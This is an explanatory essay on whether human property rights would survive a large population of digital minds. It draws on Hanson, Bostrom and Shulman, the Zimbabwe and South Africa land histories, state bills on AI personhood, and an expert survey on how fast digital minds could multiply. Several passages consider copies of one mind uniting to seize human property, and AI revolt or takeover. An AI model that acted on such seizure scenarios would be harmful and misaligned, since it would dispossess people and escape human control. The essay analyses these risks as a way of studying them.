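Oil states are suggestive evidence for this argument, though they don't all fit it. Norway has received large oil revenues for about half a century and is still a democracy that protects property. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its people. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. No government has ever been able to do without people entirely, so we can't tell whether good institutions would survive if one could.

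Fast digital minds might also make upheavals more frequent. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept their historical frequency, but in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society that had one upheaval every 200 years ran a thousand times faster, it would have one every ten weeks, or about 400 in an 80-year life. Armies and factories would probably not speed up as much as minds, so the true number should be lower, but even ten confiscations in a lifetime would make a property deed nearly useless.

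### Short people and tall people

Hanson accepted in 1994 that uploads might be able to seize everything by force, but he noted that this is true of many groups that never try. Short people, for example, could kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because nobody knows where the killing would end, and blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and their governments, or slaves and their owners.

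Hanson therefore recommended integrating uploads into society as fully as possible, so that they live and work with ordinary people and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He advised against banishing uploads to space or the oceans, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. He thought a similar argument applied to any AI system capable of wanting to revolt.

The short people in his comparison differ among themselves in religion, wealth and politics, which makes it hard for them to unite against the tall. A million copies of one mind may agree about nearly everything, so they might unite more easily. The line between biological humans and software is also unusually sharp, so digital minds could seize human property without much fear that any of them would be next. But if many digital lineages held property and distrusted one another, each would have good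 reason to defend the law.

Humans might be safer with a smaller share of resources. If humans owned 60%, digital lineages that seized it all would have 2.5 times as much as before. If humans owned 1%, the lineages would gain about 1%, which might not be worth the risk of a general fight over property.

### Farmland in Zimbabwe and South Africa

Southern Africa's recent history allows a rough test of both arguments. When Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, white people made up about 3% of its population, and roughly 6,000 white farmers owned about two-fifths of the land. The new constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for the white minority for at least seven years, and parliament abolished those seats in 1987. The constitution also restricted the government's power to take land without prompt payment for ten years.

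In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war were leading occupations of white-owned farms, and in April parliament changed the constitution anyway. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, but the government pushed out the chief justice. Of about 4,500 white farmers, only a few hundred remained a decade later.

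In South Africa, white landowners have so far kept most of their farmland. The constitution adopted after apartheid allows the government to expropriate property but requires fair compensation. According to a 2017 government audit, white people owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals, though they made up only about 8% of the population. In December 2021, 204 members of the National Assembly voted for an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation and 145 voted against, but it needed 267 votes to pass. A law that the president signed in January 2025 permits expropriation without payment in limited circumstances.

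Hanson's argument fits Zimbabwe fairly well, since most white farmers lived on large estates, socially distant from the majority. But it doesn't explain why white owners in South Africa, which had been at least as segregated, have kept so much land through three decades of majority rule. Zimbabwe also gives reason to doubt that being useful will protect a minority. The government took white-owned farms even though they employed some 300,000 people and earned much of the country's foreign currency.

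A more obvious difference is that South Africa's courts stayed independent and its constitution was harder to change. The countries also differed in other ways, such as how wealthy their minorities were and how their war or negotiations had ended. In both countries, the owners or their predecessors had acquired land under governments that denied most people equal rights, which gave the majority a strong moral case against them. Human owners could face a similar case if they got rich by owning digital minds.

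These two examples cover only a few decades, and the owners in them ran working farms. Humans after saturation might need their property rights to last for thousands of years while contributing only their consent.

### Companies, hammers and legal persons

No country lets AI systems vote, but they might gain property rights more easily, because the law already treats companies as legal persons that can own land. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could almost certainly grant AI systems some form of legal personality, and that other states would probably recognise it. Proposals so far have mostly been about liability, such as who pays when a driverless car crashes. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects American law eventually to recognise some kind of AI personhood, because courts reason by analogy and companies already have some of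 the rights of persons.

Many American legislators are trying to prevent this. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, declare that they aren't conscious, or contain related provisions. Four of the bills have passed, starting with Idaho's in 2022. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that its sponsor thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator is introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

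Ohio's proposal bears most directly on ownership. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A worldwide rule like this would keep all legal ownership with humans, as in Caplan's scenario where emulations own nothing. But a human director could still sign whatever an AI system recommended, so control over property might shift to AI systems even if humans remained the legal owners. The rule also conflicts with Hanson's advice, because minds that can't own, lend or sell anything have little to lose if property law collapses.

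The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws and bills because none expires or requires a review as the science develops. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also calls such bans premature.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and even sue humans, because these rights could protect them from serious mistreatment. It acknowledges that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Human owners face a dilemma, because digital people can buy up human land if they have property rights, but have less reason to respect anyone else's property rights if they have none themselves.

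Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system would be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, even if it felt nothing. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they don't think artificial persons should simply receive the same rights as humans, given how differently they would live. They ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other somewhat as nations do. This would stop copies from outvoting humans on human property, but would also create the kind of separation that Hanson thought made violence more likely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which they quote, would avoid the question by having developers not build any system that deserves personhood.

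### How soon could humans be a minority?

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

The survey then asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and to estimate how quickly others would follow.

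| Combined capacity for welfare equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind | Average years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few experts expected growth to take centuries or longer. By the median forecasts, digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would grow from that of a billion humans to that of a trillion in five years, doubling about every six months. Ten billion humans would then have 1% of the total.

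These figures measure how much digital minds could benefit or suffer, not how many there would be. One mind with a thousand times a human's capacity would count as much as a thousand humans. The forecasts therefore bear more directly on moral claims than on votes. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

One argument for the fast forecasts is that the hardware for a large population may already exist when the first digital mind appears. If running one mind takes about 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, running a trillion would take 10^27. Other respondents thought weak demand, energy shortages or government limits might slow the population's growth.

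The experts expected only limited public support for giving digital minds full civil rights within a decade of the first digital mind. If they are right about this and about how many digital minds there will be, humans could soon share the world with a much larger population that has no vote and little property. Hanson thought revolts were most likely under similar conditions.
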